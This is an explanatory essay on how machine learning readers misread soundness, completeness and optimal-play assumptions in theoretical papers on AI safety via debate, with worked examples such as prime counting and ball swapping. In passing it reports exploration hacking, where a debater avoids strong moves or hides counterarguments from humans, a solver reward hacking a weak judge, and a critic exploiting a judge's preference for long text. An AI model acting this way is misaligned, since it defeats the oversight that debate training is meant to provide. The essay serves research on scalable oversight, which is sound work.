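# How machine learning readers misread soundness, completeness and error bounds in AI debate papers

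## What a debate theorem states

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and argue in turns, and a judge who knows much less than either decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presented it as a way of training in which the two systems play this game against each other many times and each learns whatever helps it win. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, both should end up telling the truth.

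Whether lies really are harder to defend depends on the people and neural networks involved, and Irving and colleagues call it an empirical question. Irving and others have since studied the part that mathematics can settle. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that follows exact rules and prove theorems about who wins. Their vocabulary comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory dating from 1985, in which a weak party checks the claims of a strong party it has no reason to trust. A typical theorem has the form "this protocol decides that class of problems with completeness c and soundness s." A machine learning reader, used to accuracy, loss and test sets, may never have seen either term used in this sense.

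### Problems, provers and oracles

Theorists first reduce every question to yes or no. A "language" is the set of all inputs for which the right answer is yes, and to decide a language is to determine whether any given input is in it. The lists of whole numbers that contain no odd number form a language, and so, at least in principle, do the contracts that a careful lawyer would approve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a language to represent a class of yes-or-no questions in ordinary prose, whose answers may depend on human judgement. A standard translation turns requests with longer answers, such as "write me a plan", into yes-or-no problems. A "claim" is then always that some input x belongs to some language L, which is either true or false.

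The prover is the powerful party that argues for an answer and may lie. The verifier is the weaker party that follows fixed rules and decides. Papers on debate also call the prover a debater and the verifier a judge. A debate has two provers, usually named Alice, who argues for yes, and Bob, who argues for no.

An oracle is a black box that answers any party's question in one step. Debate theorists use an oracle to model human judgement, and they carefully count the verifier's questions to it because each one represents human working time.

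The theorems also refer to classes of problems. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. Their theorem, the best known in the field, is that debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge solves every problem in PSPACE.

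### One prover and two balls

The two guarantees are easiest to see with a single prover. In this example, a prover who can see colour hands a colour-blind verifier two balls that look identical to him, and claims that they differ in colour. The verifier holds one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin. He swaps the balls if it lands heads and leaves them if it lands tails. He then shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. The verifier accepts the claim if the prover answers correctly and rejects it otherwise.

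If the claim is true, an honest prover sees whether the red ball changed hands and answers correctly every time. If the claim is false, both balls are the same red, and nothing the prover sees depends on the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and the guess is right with probability exactly 1/2.

Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least c if its prover plays honestly. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s, whatever the prover does. The ball protocol has c = 1 and s = 1/2. Because s is the soundness error, smaller is better, and a protocol that never accepts a false claim has s = 0.

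*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a paper on checking AI systems with one prover instead of two, gives the standard formal version. For every x in the language, some honest prover strategy makes the verifier accept with probability 1. For every x outside the language and every prover algorithm, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, the paper's symbol for s. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of soundness, according to which provers "every prover" includes. Statistical soundness holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, while computational soundness holds only against those that run in polynomial time. A protocol with only computational soundness is called an argument instead of a proof.

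The probability in both guarantees is over the verifier's own coin tosses, not over a distribution of questions. In the ball game, s = 1/2 does not mean that only half of all same-coloured pairs can fool the verifier, because a guessing prover can fool him half of the time with any such pair.

In a single-prover protocol, no one tries to make the verifier reject a true claim. The prover tries to make the verifier accept and the verifier follows the rules, so completeness amounts to checking that the honest strategy works. Soundness is usually the hard part of the design, because the verifier faces an unrestricted cheating prover without help.

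### Two provers, and an adversary on both sides

In a protocol with a second prover, Bob tries to make the verifier reject the claim even when it is true, and he may use any strategy to do so.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol (Definition 4.1) as a triple (A, B, V) consisting of an honest Alice, an honest Bob and a verifier. A and B run within time P_time. V runs within time V_time and makes at most q queries to the oracle. For any c and s with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, the protocol decides the language L with completeness c and soundness s if two conditions hold.

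- Completeness: if x is in L, then for every Bob, including one with unlimited time, V accepts with probability at least c after a debate between the honest Alice and that Bob.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every Alice, including one with unlimited time, V accepts with probability at most s after a debate between that Alice and the honest Bob.

| | One prover | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| True claim (completeness) | The prover is honest and nobody opposes. V accepts with probability at least c. | Alice is honest and Bob may do anything. V accepts with probability at least c. |
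| False claim (soundness) | The prover may do anything and the verifier has no help. V accepts with probability at most s. | Alice may do anything and Bob is honest. V accepts with probability at most s. |

Adding an opposing debater makes completeness harder to achieve, because the honest debater must withstand an attack. It makes soundness easier, because the opponent helps the verifier reject false claims, but the guarantee is weaker, since it holds only if that opponent takes part and plays properly.

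A made-up protocol shows both effects. Let L be the set of lists of 1,000 even numbers. Alice claims that a certain list of 1,000 whole numbers is in L, and Bob may point at one entry. The verifier reads only that entry out of the 1,000, rejects if it is odd, and accepts otherwise. The honest Bob reads the whole list and points at an odd entry if there is one. If the claim is true, Bob has no odd entry to point at, so the verifier always accepts and c = 1. If the claim is false, the honest Bob finds an odd entry whatever Alice has said about the list, so the verifier always rejects and s = 0.

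Now suppose one entry on each list is smudged, and the verifier misreads it three times in ten. If the verifier picked entries at random, the smudge would spoil about 3 verdicts in 10,000. But Bob chooses which entry the verifier checks. On a true claim, a dishonest Bob points to the smudge, and the verifier wrongly rejects with probability 0.3, so c falls to 0.7. On a false claim where the smudged entry is the only odd one, an honest Bob has to point to it too, and the verifier wrongly accepts with probability 0.3, so s rises to 0.3. The smudge determines both numbers even though its average effect is negligible, because both are worst-case bounds and an opponent will look for the flaw.

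If Bob points at random instead of playing the honest strategy, and the list has a single odd entry, clearly printed, the verifier accepts the false claim 999 times in 1,000. This does not contradict the value of s, because soundness in a debate covers every possible Alice, but only against the honest Bob. If neither debater plays the honest strategy, Definition 4.1 gives no bound.

Here, "honest" refers to the strategy that the protocol prescribes for the side with the correct answer, whatever the debater's motives. A model that is willing to lie counts as honest if it follows B exactly in order to win, while a sincere model that plays B badly does not.

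Because 1/2 lies between c and s, the honest side is more likely than not to win any debate. Soundness means that on a false claim the honest Bob wins with probability at least 1 − s. With c = 0.7 and s = 0.3, an honest debater in either role wins with probability at least 0.7. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the pair 3/5 and 2/5 for uncertain human judgement, which gives an honest debater at least a 3/5 chance of winning. When nothing is random, the definition doesn't need probabilities. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) has only deterministic players, labelled Prover 0 and Prover 1, and requires that the honest prover can force the correct outcome against any strategy of the other. In the notation of Definition 4.1, that is c = 1 and s = 0.

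The time limits in the definition are important but easy to miss. The honest players must run within P_time, while their opponents have no limit. The original 2018 setting allowed the honest player unlimited time too, which makes it less useful for training actual models.

The other is the order in which the players are chosen. The triple (A, B, V) is fixed before the opponent is chosen, so a single honest Bob has to work against every possible Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind for a new protocol. It contrasts them with the weaker soundness of an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which some Bob beats each dishonest Alice, but which Bob it is may depend on her strategy. In training, this means that the honest Bob to be learned is fixed under the new protocol but may change with Alice's strategy under the earlier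 one.

### Soundness in logic and accuracy on a test set

Logic also uses the terms soundness and completeness, with related meanings. A formal proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true (in the sense of truth that the system is meant to capture). In both fields, soundness is about rejecting false statements and completeness is about accepting true ones. But in logic these properties are all-or-nothing and involve no players or probabilities, so a value such as "soundness 1/3" has no meaning there. In a debate protocol, c = 0.9 means that honest Alice may lose up to one in ten of the debates she ought to win, which has nothing to do with Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

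Soundness has another meaning in philosophy, where a sound argument is a valid one with true premises. In a debate theorem, soundness is a property of the protocol, not of any particular argument. Alice can make any number of bad arguments under a protocol with excellent soundness, but she should expect to lose with them if Bob is honest.

Machine learning readers have the most trouble when they compare c and s to accuracy, because both look like scores. The closest classifier metrics are the true positive rate, for which c is a lower bound, and the false positive rate, for which s is an upper bound. But a measured rate is an average over a collected set of examples, while c and s hold for each input separately, including the hardest.

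In the ball game, the verifier's accuracy depends on how many of the pairs differ in colour, even though c = 1 and s = 1/2 throughout. Suppose the prover always claims a difference and guesses when there is none. If 90 of 100 pairs differ, the verifier accepts all 90 true claims and, on average, 5 of the 10 false ones, for an accuracy of 95%. If only 10 pairs differ, he accepts all 10 true claims and about 45 of the 90 false ones, for an accuracy of 55%.

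The share of accepted claims that are false changes even more, from about 5% (5 of 95) in the first batch to about 82% (45 of 55) in the second. Neither figure is the soundness error s, which bounds the chance that the verifier accepts a claim given that the claim is false. To find the chance that an accepted claim is false, a reader also needs to know how common false claims were among those judged, and no debate theorem provides that.

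A test score also cannot stand in for the soundness error s, because a test covers only the cheating strategies somebody tried, while soundness covers all of them. Suppose the verifier's coin is faulty and alternates between heads and tails. In a test, provers who guess would still fool him about half the time, which suggests s = 1/2. But a prover who spots the pattern can fool him every time, so after a few rounds the true soundness error is 1.

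Irving and colleagues report ordinary test accuracy. In their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, two agents tried to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of each image. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These figures are averages over images, for the particular agents used. Writing c = 0.889 for the six-pixel result would be a mistake, because the experiment did not and could not test every possible opponent on every possible image.

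Some debate theorems average over questions. As Li and colleagues describe it, prover-estimator debate is sound on average over a distribution of inputs, which is enough to show that training leads to debaters who are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Their own protocol has a guarantee for each individual question. The difference matters if the questions that go wrong are the important ones. A 1% failure rate could include every question about a single dangerous subject. The prover-estimator theorem averages only over inputs, though, so it still covers every strategy a dishonest Alice might adopt, which no test set does.

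### How anyone can tell that readers go wrong

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often readers misread these theorems or which mistakes are most common. The evidence consists of sentences in the papers that a newcomer can easily misread and public exchanges in which one reader corrects another.

In Definition 4.1, "soundness s" sounds like an amount of soundness, where more is better, but s is a probability of failure. Chen and colleagues write "soundness error" in their theorems, which is clearer, but they also use a "soundness parameter" σ, where the error is 2 to the power −σ. A larger σ is therefore better, and σ = 20 puts the error just under one in a million. A reader who applies one paper's convention to the other will rank two protocols in the wrong order.

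In the abstract of the same 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, and "that one of them is truthful". The point about truthfulness is fair as a remark about using debate in practice, since the guarantees don't cover a debate in which both players ignore the honest strategy. But it is misleading as a description of the theorems, because Definition 4.1 doesn't assume that either model is truthful by nature. It sets one condition for an honest Alice and another for an honest Bob, and because honest play is more likely than not to win against any opponent, a debater trying to win has a reason to play honestly. Chen and colleagues make this connection later in the paper, where they trace the truthfulness assumption back to incentives. The definition doesn't assume equal ability either, since it gives the dishonest side unlimited time.

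The fullest public correction is to Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 forum post *The limits of AI safety via debate*, which he wrote in about five hours as the final project for an AI safety course. The post lists six assumptions that debate depends on. After the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments, Hobbhahn kept the original claims and added the corrections beside them.

Hobbhahn claimed that debate is unfair to whoever defends a compound statement. Someone who wants to convince a person from the year 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite this morning must show both that such a thing is possible and that it happened, while the opponent needs to refute only one. Shah replied that the opponent has to choose which part to attack and cannot return to the other, so the debate follows a single path through the argument, however many branches it has. Hobbhahn misreported this reply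 in his first correction and had to issue a second.

The last assumption on Hobbhahn's list is that the AI is not deceptive. This is nearly the reverse of Definition 4.1, where both conditions must hold against every deceptive opponent. The correction doesn't resolve his underlying worry, though, which is about the judge. He imagined two debaters who know that current physics is mistaken, and a human judge who stops listening before the honest one has finished explaining why. No choice of c and s addresses this worry. He and Shah eventually agreed that everything depends on the 2018 paper's claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The exchange involves only one careful reader, and because he was discussing debate with human judges, it is better evidence of how people misunderstand the idea of debate than of how they misread a theorem.

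When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, Beth Barnes, a researcher who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied under the post. Obfuscated arguments are false arguments split into so many steps that neither debater can efficiently find the one that is wrong. Barnes called the formal work a big accomplishment, but wrote that it should not do much to change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, as Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged in the post. Barnes also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

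## Forgetting that the guarantee assumes optimal play: the 2018 debate theorem

The best-known theorem about debate has no completeness or soundness parameters. In Theorem 1 of their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The assumption of optimal play takes the place of the error bounds that a later paper would state. Readers who miss this assumption come away believing that a weak judge can oversee two strong AI systems on very hard questions. Irving and colleagues proved only that the judge reaches the right answer if the side that deserves to win never misses a winning move.

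### Theorem 1 and its proof

Logicians write ∃x for "there is an x such that" and ∀y for "for every y". Take a debate of two moves. Alice plays x, Bob replies with y, and the judge, an algorithm called H, reads the question q and both moves and outputs 1 if Alice wins or 0 if Bob does. Alice can force a win exactly when this formula is true:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

A small game shows what the formula requires of the players. Alice claims that there is a whole number x from 1 to 3 such that x + y is not 5 for any whole number y from 1 to 3. She picks x, then Bob picks y. Her claim is true, and she wins by playing 1, because the sum is then at most 4. If she plays 2 or 3, Bob can reply with 3 or 2 and win even though her claim was true. If 5 is replaced with 4, the claim is false, and Bob can beat any x, but he has to work out the right reply, 4 − x. If he always plays 2, he wins only when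 Alice plays 2.

In general, if it is false that some x beats every y, then for every x some y beats it. So exactly one debater can force a win, Alice if the claim is true and Bob if it is false. Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers (∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ and so on), and negating the claim swaps them in the same way at any length.

Irving and colleagues then cite the textbook theorem that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of rounds such that the correct answer to q is yes exactly when the alternating formula is true. With that H as judge, Alice can force a win if and only if the correct answer is yes, which completes the proof.

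The 2018 debate theorem relies mostly on a textbook theorem, and the idea behind that theorem explains why debates can be short. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible memory states, so it can run for about 2ᵐ steps before it must stop or repeat itself. Alice claims that the program gives a certain output and states the contents of the memory at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice states the memory at the middle of that half, and they continue in this way. After about m rounds they disagree over a single step, which H can check directly. Written as a formula, the debate alternates between "there is a midpoint" for Alice's moves and "for either half" for Bob's.

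The proof, like Definition 4.1, requires good play only from the debater with the right answer, although "optimal play" sounds like a condition on both debaters. If that debater plays perfectly, the debate has completeness 1 and soundness error 0, but Theorem 1 gives no bounds for almost perfect play. Machine learning readers tend to expect a method that works at the optimum to work nearly as well near it, and the theorem doesn't support that expectation.

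### Counting primes from 0 to 15

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes lie below some large number. For a smaller example, the range from 0 to 15 contains six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to split any count Bob disputes into counts for the two halves of its range, and the judge checks that these add up to the disputed count.

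| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge has done four additions and tested one number. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have avoided it, because correct counts for the two halves would add up to six.

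Bob's part looks easy in the table because he always knows which half has the false count. If he picked halves at random, he would catch Alice 1 time in 16, because she gives a true count for one half at every split and he would have to pick the other half four times in a row. After one wrong pick he can't catch her, since every count she gives from then on is correct.

Even a skilled Bob may not do much better when the range is longer. A range of 1,048,576 numbers takes twenty halvings. If Bob identifies the false half 90% of the time at each step, a respectable accuracy for a classifier, he wins 0.9²⁰ of the debates, or about 12%. To win 90% of the debates, he would need an accuracy of about 99.5% at each step.

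Alice faces the same demand when she is telling the truth. Suppose she correctly claims that there are six primes from 0 to 15, but says each half contains three when the halves actually contain four and two. She now has to defend a false count, and a skilled Bob can pursue that error through further splits and win, even though her original claim was true.

With larger numbers, playing well becomes impossible in practice. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes only 200 halvings and the judge has little work to do. Bob, however, needs exact counts of primes in extremely long ranges. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. At each turn Bob has two options, one of which wins, but if Alice somehow has the true figures and hides one false prime among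 them, he can only guess which option to choose.

Making the debaters equally weak does not fix this. If Alice cannot count the primes either, she almost certainly gives wrong counts for the halves even when her total is right. Bob can then dispute either half, wait until the range is short enough to count, and win, so the judge rejects true claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their 2023 paper with this objection and address it in Definition 4.1 by capping the honest side's running time. But *Debate is efficient with your time*, from 2026, again lets the debaters compute without limit and lists computationally limited debaters among its open problems. Readers therefore can't tell which assumption a debate theorem makes from its recent date.

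### A strategy that exists, pays and can be learned

Readers often treat three claims as one: that a winning strategy exists for the side with the right answer, that playing it earns that side the most reward, and that training leads a real model to play it. Theorem 1 proves the first.

Alice's incentive to be honest depends on her opponent. Against a perfect Bob, a lying Alice always loses, so she does best to tell the truth. But if Bob always disputes the left half, Alice can claim seven primes, put the extra one on the right, and win every debate. Telling the truth would win just as often, so her reward gives her no reason to prefer it. Against the Bob who guesses at random, the truth always wins, but the lie still wins 15 times in 16. With twenty halvings, lying loses her only about one debate in a million, a difference too small to affect any training run. Her incentive to be honest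 is strong only if Bob is already good, and Bob is supposed to become good through the same training.

Irving and colleagues hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this holds, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone. They list separately the hope that some version of gradient descent can find such an equilibrium, at least approximately. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE.

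One of the most useful hedges in "AI safety via debate" is a footnote explaining why the paper refers to Nash equilibria instead of optimal play. One reason is that some versions of the game have simultaneous moves. The other is that limited model capacity can make a game of perfect information, like chess, behave like one with hidden information, like poker. In the prime count example, Bob hears Alice say "four and three". If he cannot count primes, he cannot tell a position where the four is false from one where the three is false, so he has to play as if some information were hidden, even though he can see all of it.

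In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei concede that no practical system can achieve optimal play, so their approach depends on what happens when play is close to optimal. They hope that debaters near the optimum still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also know of no theory that explains why self-play, in which a model trains against itself, should converge to optimal play. In one possible failure they describe, both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because neither is lying, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

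Their experiment with handwritten digits did not test learning either, because the debaters were not trained. They chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game (10,000 per move here), and they had full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues present this as a model of debaters at the limit, with no generalisation errors. The 88.9% accuracy they report is therefore a result about near-optimal play, which still left the judge wrong on one image in nine.

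*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes the same separation. It outlines what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate: that a pair of efficient models at the game's equilibrium exists, that the game rewards correct answers there, and that training has reached it. A mathematical proof can establish that the models exist, but the institute's team had much less evidence that training would succeed. They note that fast algorithms can solve games of the relevant type when every strategy fits in a table, which is not the case for debate. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strong moves so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument that it would prefer to keep from humans. The team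 did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. The practical conclusion of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which contains the protocol they had in mind, also depends on training converging to the right equilibrium.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between an optimal strategy existing and debaters learning it. It models debaters as learners who do not know the judge's rule and have to infer it from verdicts. In its simplest example, the same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly. A Proposer names an answer and backs it with one of two arguments, and a Responder replies. If the Proposer uses the conclusive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder does. If the Proposer uses the other argument, the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder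 names. Neither debater knows the true answer or which argument is conclusive.

A winning strategy exists, since the Proposer only has to combine the true answer with the conclusive argument. The Proposer starts with one of the four combinations at random, keeps it while it wins, and drops it for good when it loses. If the Responder's goal is to minimize its worst-case number of losses, every Responder strategy does equally well, because a Proposer who starts with the winning combination wins every round. Even a Responder who just repeats the Proposer's answer is optimal by that standard.

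A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. Against this echoing Responder, it then wins every round and never changes its play, so the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, however long they play. If the Responder instead contradicts the Proposer every time, the expected number of wrong answers over the whole run is at most 1.5.

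The echoing Responder is contrived, and a network rewarded for winning would soon find that contradicting earns more reward. Still, the example shows that "optimal" can mean something useless for learning. Lechner and colleagues propose judging debaters by regret, which for the Responder means counting only the losses it could have avoided. Their next example shows that regret doesn't fully solve the problem, because two opposed debaters can minimise their worst-case regret and still be wrong in half of the rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to work out the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Both games are invented, so they show that learning can fail but not how often it does.

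Experiments with large models are more encouraging but messier. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to get higher rewards from the judge while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high through much more training.

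That result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs with no limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters who face no such restrictions will probably end up exploiting the judge, and they report that Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a critic do so with spurious objections in a similar experiment. Training worked in the runs without a limit, since the critic learned what the game rewarded. The claim that honesty is the best strategy failed because writing at length worked better with that judge.

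### Debate without optimal play, and the class NP

Some readers believe that debate still reaches NP without optimal play. The idea appears in a 2020 forum post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who ranked methods of training safe AI by the hardest complexity class each could handle. In his ranking, a method reaches a class if the human has some strategy under which every optimal model answers all the problems in the class correctly, so the human can trust the answers only if the model is known to be optimal. He then added, attributing the point to Irving and colleagues, that debate reaches only NP if one does not assume optimal play and restricts debate to problems that a polynomial-time human can judge.

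One commenter could not find that remark in the 2018 paper and decided that Hubinger must have meant something simpler, that a polynomial-time judge who checks answers directly can answer NP questions. Hubinger agreed. The closest statement in the paper is a parenthesis in the abstract, "direct judging answers only NP questions". It describes a judge who looks at one model's answer without a debate, not a debate between players who make mistakes.

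Direct judging also depends on a strong player. In their table of complexity classes, Irving and colleagues give NP the formula ∃x H(q, x) and pair it with reinforcement learning by a single agent. Their commentary describes x as a witness, or checkable piece of evidence, "found by the ML model". Finding the witness is optimal play in a game with one move. In a logic puzzle with 300 yes-or-no variables, for example, the judge can quickly check a proposed solution, but there are 2³⁰⁰ candidates, and a model that cannot find a solution has no witness to present. Without an agent that finds witnesses, the judge is limited to the problems it can solve alone, which are those in P.

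Weak play causes different errors when a single model produces a witness than when two models debate, and the difference matters for safety. When a single model has to produce a witness, a weak model fails to prove some true claims, but no model can prove a false claim, because a false claim has no witness. Weak play therefore reduces completeness but leaves the soundness error at 0. In a debate, the judge can also accept false claims if Bob plays weakly.

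Another commenter under Hubinger's post went further, arguing that nobody can build the equilibrium debaters, because they would solve problems outside P and no machine can do that in practice. Safety arguments about the equilibrium would therefore not cover any debaters that people do build. This reasoning assumes that P and PSPACE differ, as nearly all complexity theorists expect. Hubinger accepted the gist and replied that guarantees that hold away from equilibrium were then needed.

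The argument only rules out a debater who plays perfectly on every PSPACE question of every size. The proof of Theorem 1 applies to each question separately, so the verdict is correct on any question where the side with the right answer finds its winning replies, however the debaters play on harder questions. Those replies are easy to find in the count from 0 to 15.

### Whether one debater has to be truthful

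Irving and colleagues stress that nobody in their game has to lie. Each debater chooses what to argue for, and both may argue for the same answer. They hope that both will tell the truth after training. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes one truthful model, but this treats a hoped-for result of the game as a premise, so the objection fits Theorem 1 no better than it fits Definition 4.1.

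"AI safety via debate" fixed one debater as honest and the other as a liar in its digit experiment, and a reader could easily mistake this test setup for part of the theory. If an honest player beats every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that learns to play optimally will be honest without being assigned that role.

However, drawing a conclusion from a finished debate requires some assumption about the debaters. Suppose Bob responds to Alice's claim of seven primes by wrongly choosing to dispute the range from 0 to 7, where her counts are all true. Three more halvings can lead to the number 7, which is prime. The judge has then seen four correct sums and a prime number, and gives Alice the win. Her false count for 8 to 15 goes undetected because Bob never disputed it.

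Abram Demski's forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* discusses this feature of the judge's job. To rule on a computation too large to inspect, the judge has to take each debater's claims as true until the other refutes them, which Demski thinks amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. He finds this a strange thing to ask of a human judge. If the judge weighs every claim on its merits instead, he argues, debate can handle problems in NP, and the later rounds protect the judge from manipulation. A commenter replied that the missing premise is instead that the debaters are strong enough to find the whole tree of supporting arguments or, equivalently, that training has found the game's equilibrium.

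The commenter's version is better because a sincere debater can still play badly. If Bob is sincere but right only nine times in ten at each of twenty steps, his opponent's lie gets through in 88% of debates. The judge needs to believe that the debater with the right answer is trying to win and can find the winning replies.

Part of the objection by Chen and colleagues holds however it is worded, because the verifier in a debate needs a competent Bob, while the verifier in their single-prover protocols does not need an opponent. Their protocols only work for restricted problems, where either the result survives a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle or the oracle has a special algebraic structure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows how much Bob's competence matters. In its experiment on programming and logic tasks, debate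 improved the verdicts only when the critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when reading the answer alone.

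## Taking completeness for soundness: "completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5" in doubly-efficient debate

Unlike the 2018 theorem, Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives numbers for completeness and soundness. They prove that a debate can settle questions that depend on uncertain human judgement, with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. This means that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 when Alice plays the honest strategy, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/5 when Bob does. Because the fractions add up to one, a machine learning reader may take them for a score and its complement, as if the judge were right 60% of the time and wrong 40%. A reader who takes both for grades will wrongly conclude that the protocol does worse on soundness than on completeness.

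### A debate about uncertain judgements

Theorem 6.2 concerns tasks that a person could do by following written instructions and asking for human judgement along the way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, leave out any with a clear methodological flaw, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the theorem models human judgement as an oracle that answers yes with some probability. The result of the whole task is then uncertain too. A claim counts as true if the full task would end in yes more than two-thirds of the time, and as false if it would do so less than one-third of the time.

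Alice defends the claim, and the debate goes through the task one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the results so far. For example, she puts it at 3/4 that a human rater would call a certain study clearly flawed.
2. The two debaters draw the step's outcome together. Each contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole number from the sum. If the result is at most 3/4, the step counts as a yes.
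3. Bob may stop the debate, and the honest Bob does so if Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If Bob stops, the judge puts that one question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides who wins.

The joint draw prevents either debater from choosing the outcome. Suppose the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. Their sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one number is truly random and neither debater can pick a number after seeing the opponent's. The protocol therefore uses cross-examination, in which each debater requests a number from a separate copy of the opponent, and the copies cannot communicate.

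Bob and the judge know the human probabilities only from samples, so they cannot detect tiny inaccuracies. Alice can therefore misstate every probability slightly in her favour, and over thousands of steps these errors could add up. To limit this, the theorem requires the task to be stable, meaning that if every human probability shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a final yes shifts by less than K times that amount. The judge's tolerance for error shrinks as K grows, which keeps the total effect of undetected errors below 1/150.

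### Where 3/5 and 2/5 come from

A task with a single step illustrates most of the mechanism. Suppose the question is whether a reviewer would approve a plan, and 70% of reviewers would. The claim is true, and the honest Alice states 0.7. If Bob lets the draw go ahead, she wins 70% of the time. If he stops the debate, the judge finds a share close to 0.7 and accepts with probability at least 98%. Bob therefore does better by letting the draw go ahead, and Alice loses 30% of the time even though nobody has lied and the judge has made no mistake.

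Now suppose only 30% of reviewers would approve, so the claim is false. If Alice states 0.7, the honest Bob stops the debate, the judge finds a share near 0.3, and she almost always loses. If she states 0.3 or slightly more, Bob has nothing to object to, and the draw gives her a win about 30% of the time. A dishonest Alice therefore does best by stating a share very close to the true one and relying on the draw.

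The general proof works the same way. For a false claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the 1/3 chance that the full task ends in yes. They add 1/150 for undetected shading and 1/25 and 1/50 for sampling errors, for a total of exactly 2/5. For a true claim, they start from 2/3, subtract 1/150 and allow for two further losses of 2% each, which leaves about 0.634, and they round this down to 3/5. Someone who carried out the whole task by hand, without debate, could already be wrong up to one time in three. Debate adds at most 1/15 to the chance of accepting a false claim.

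A reader who takes "soundness 2/5" to mean that 40% of lies succeed is therefore off by a factor of ten. If Alice misstates a probability by more than the protocol's margin and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts less than one time in 25. The completeness and soundness bounds also improve when the task gives clearer answers. If the full task came out right 99 times in 100, the same calculation would give a true claim at least a 94% chance of acceptance and a false one at most 8%.

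Theorem 6.2 guarantees nothing about the verdict on a contested question. If careful people following the instructions would answer yes about half of the time, the claim counts as neither true nor false, so a reader who hopes to use debate for such questions cannot rely on the 3/5 completeness figure.

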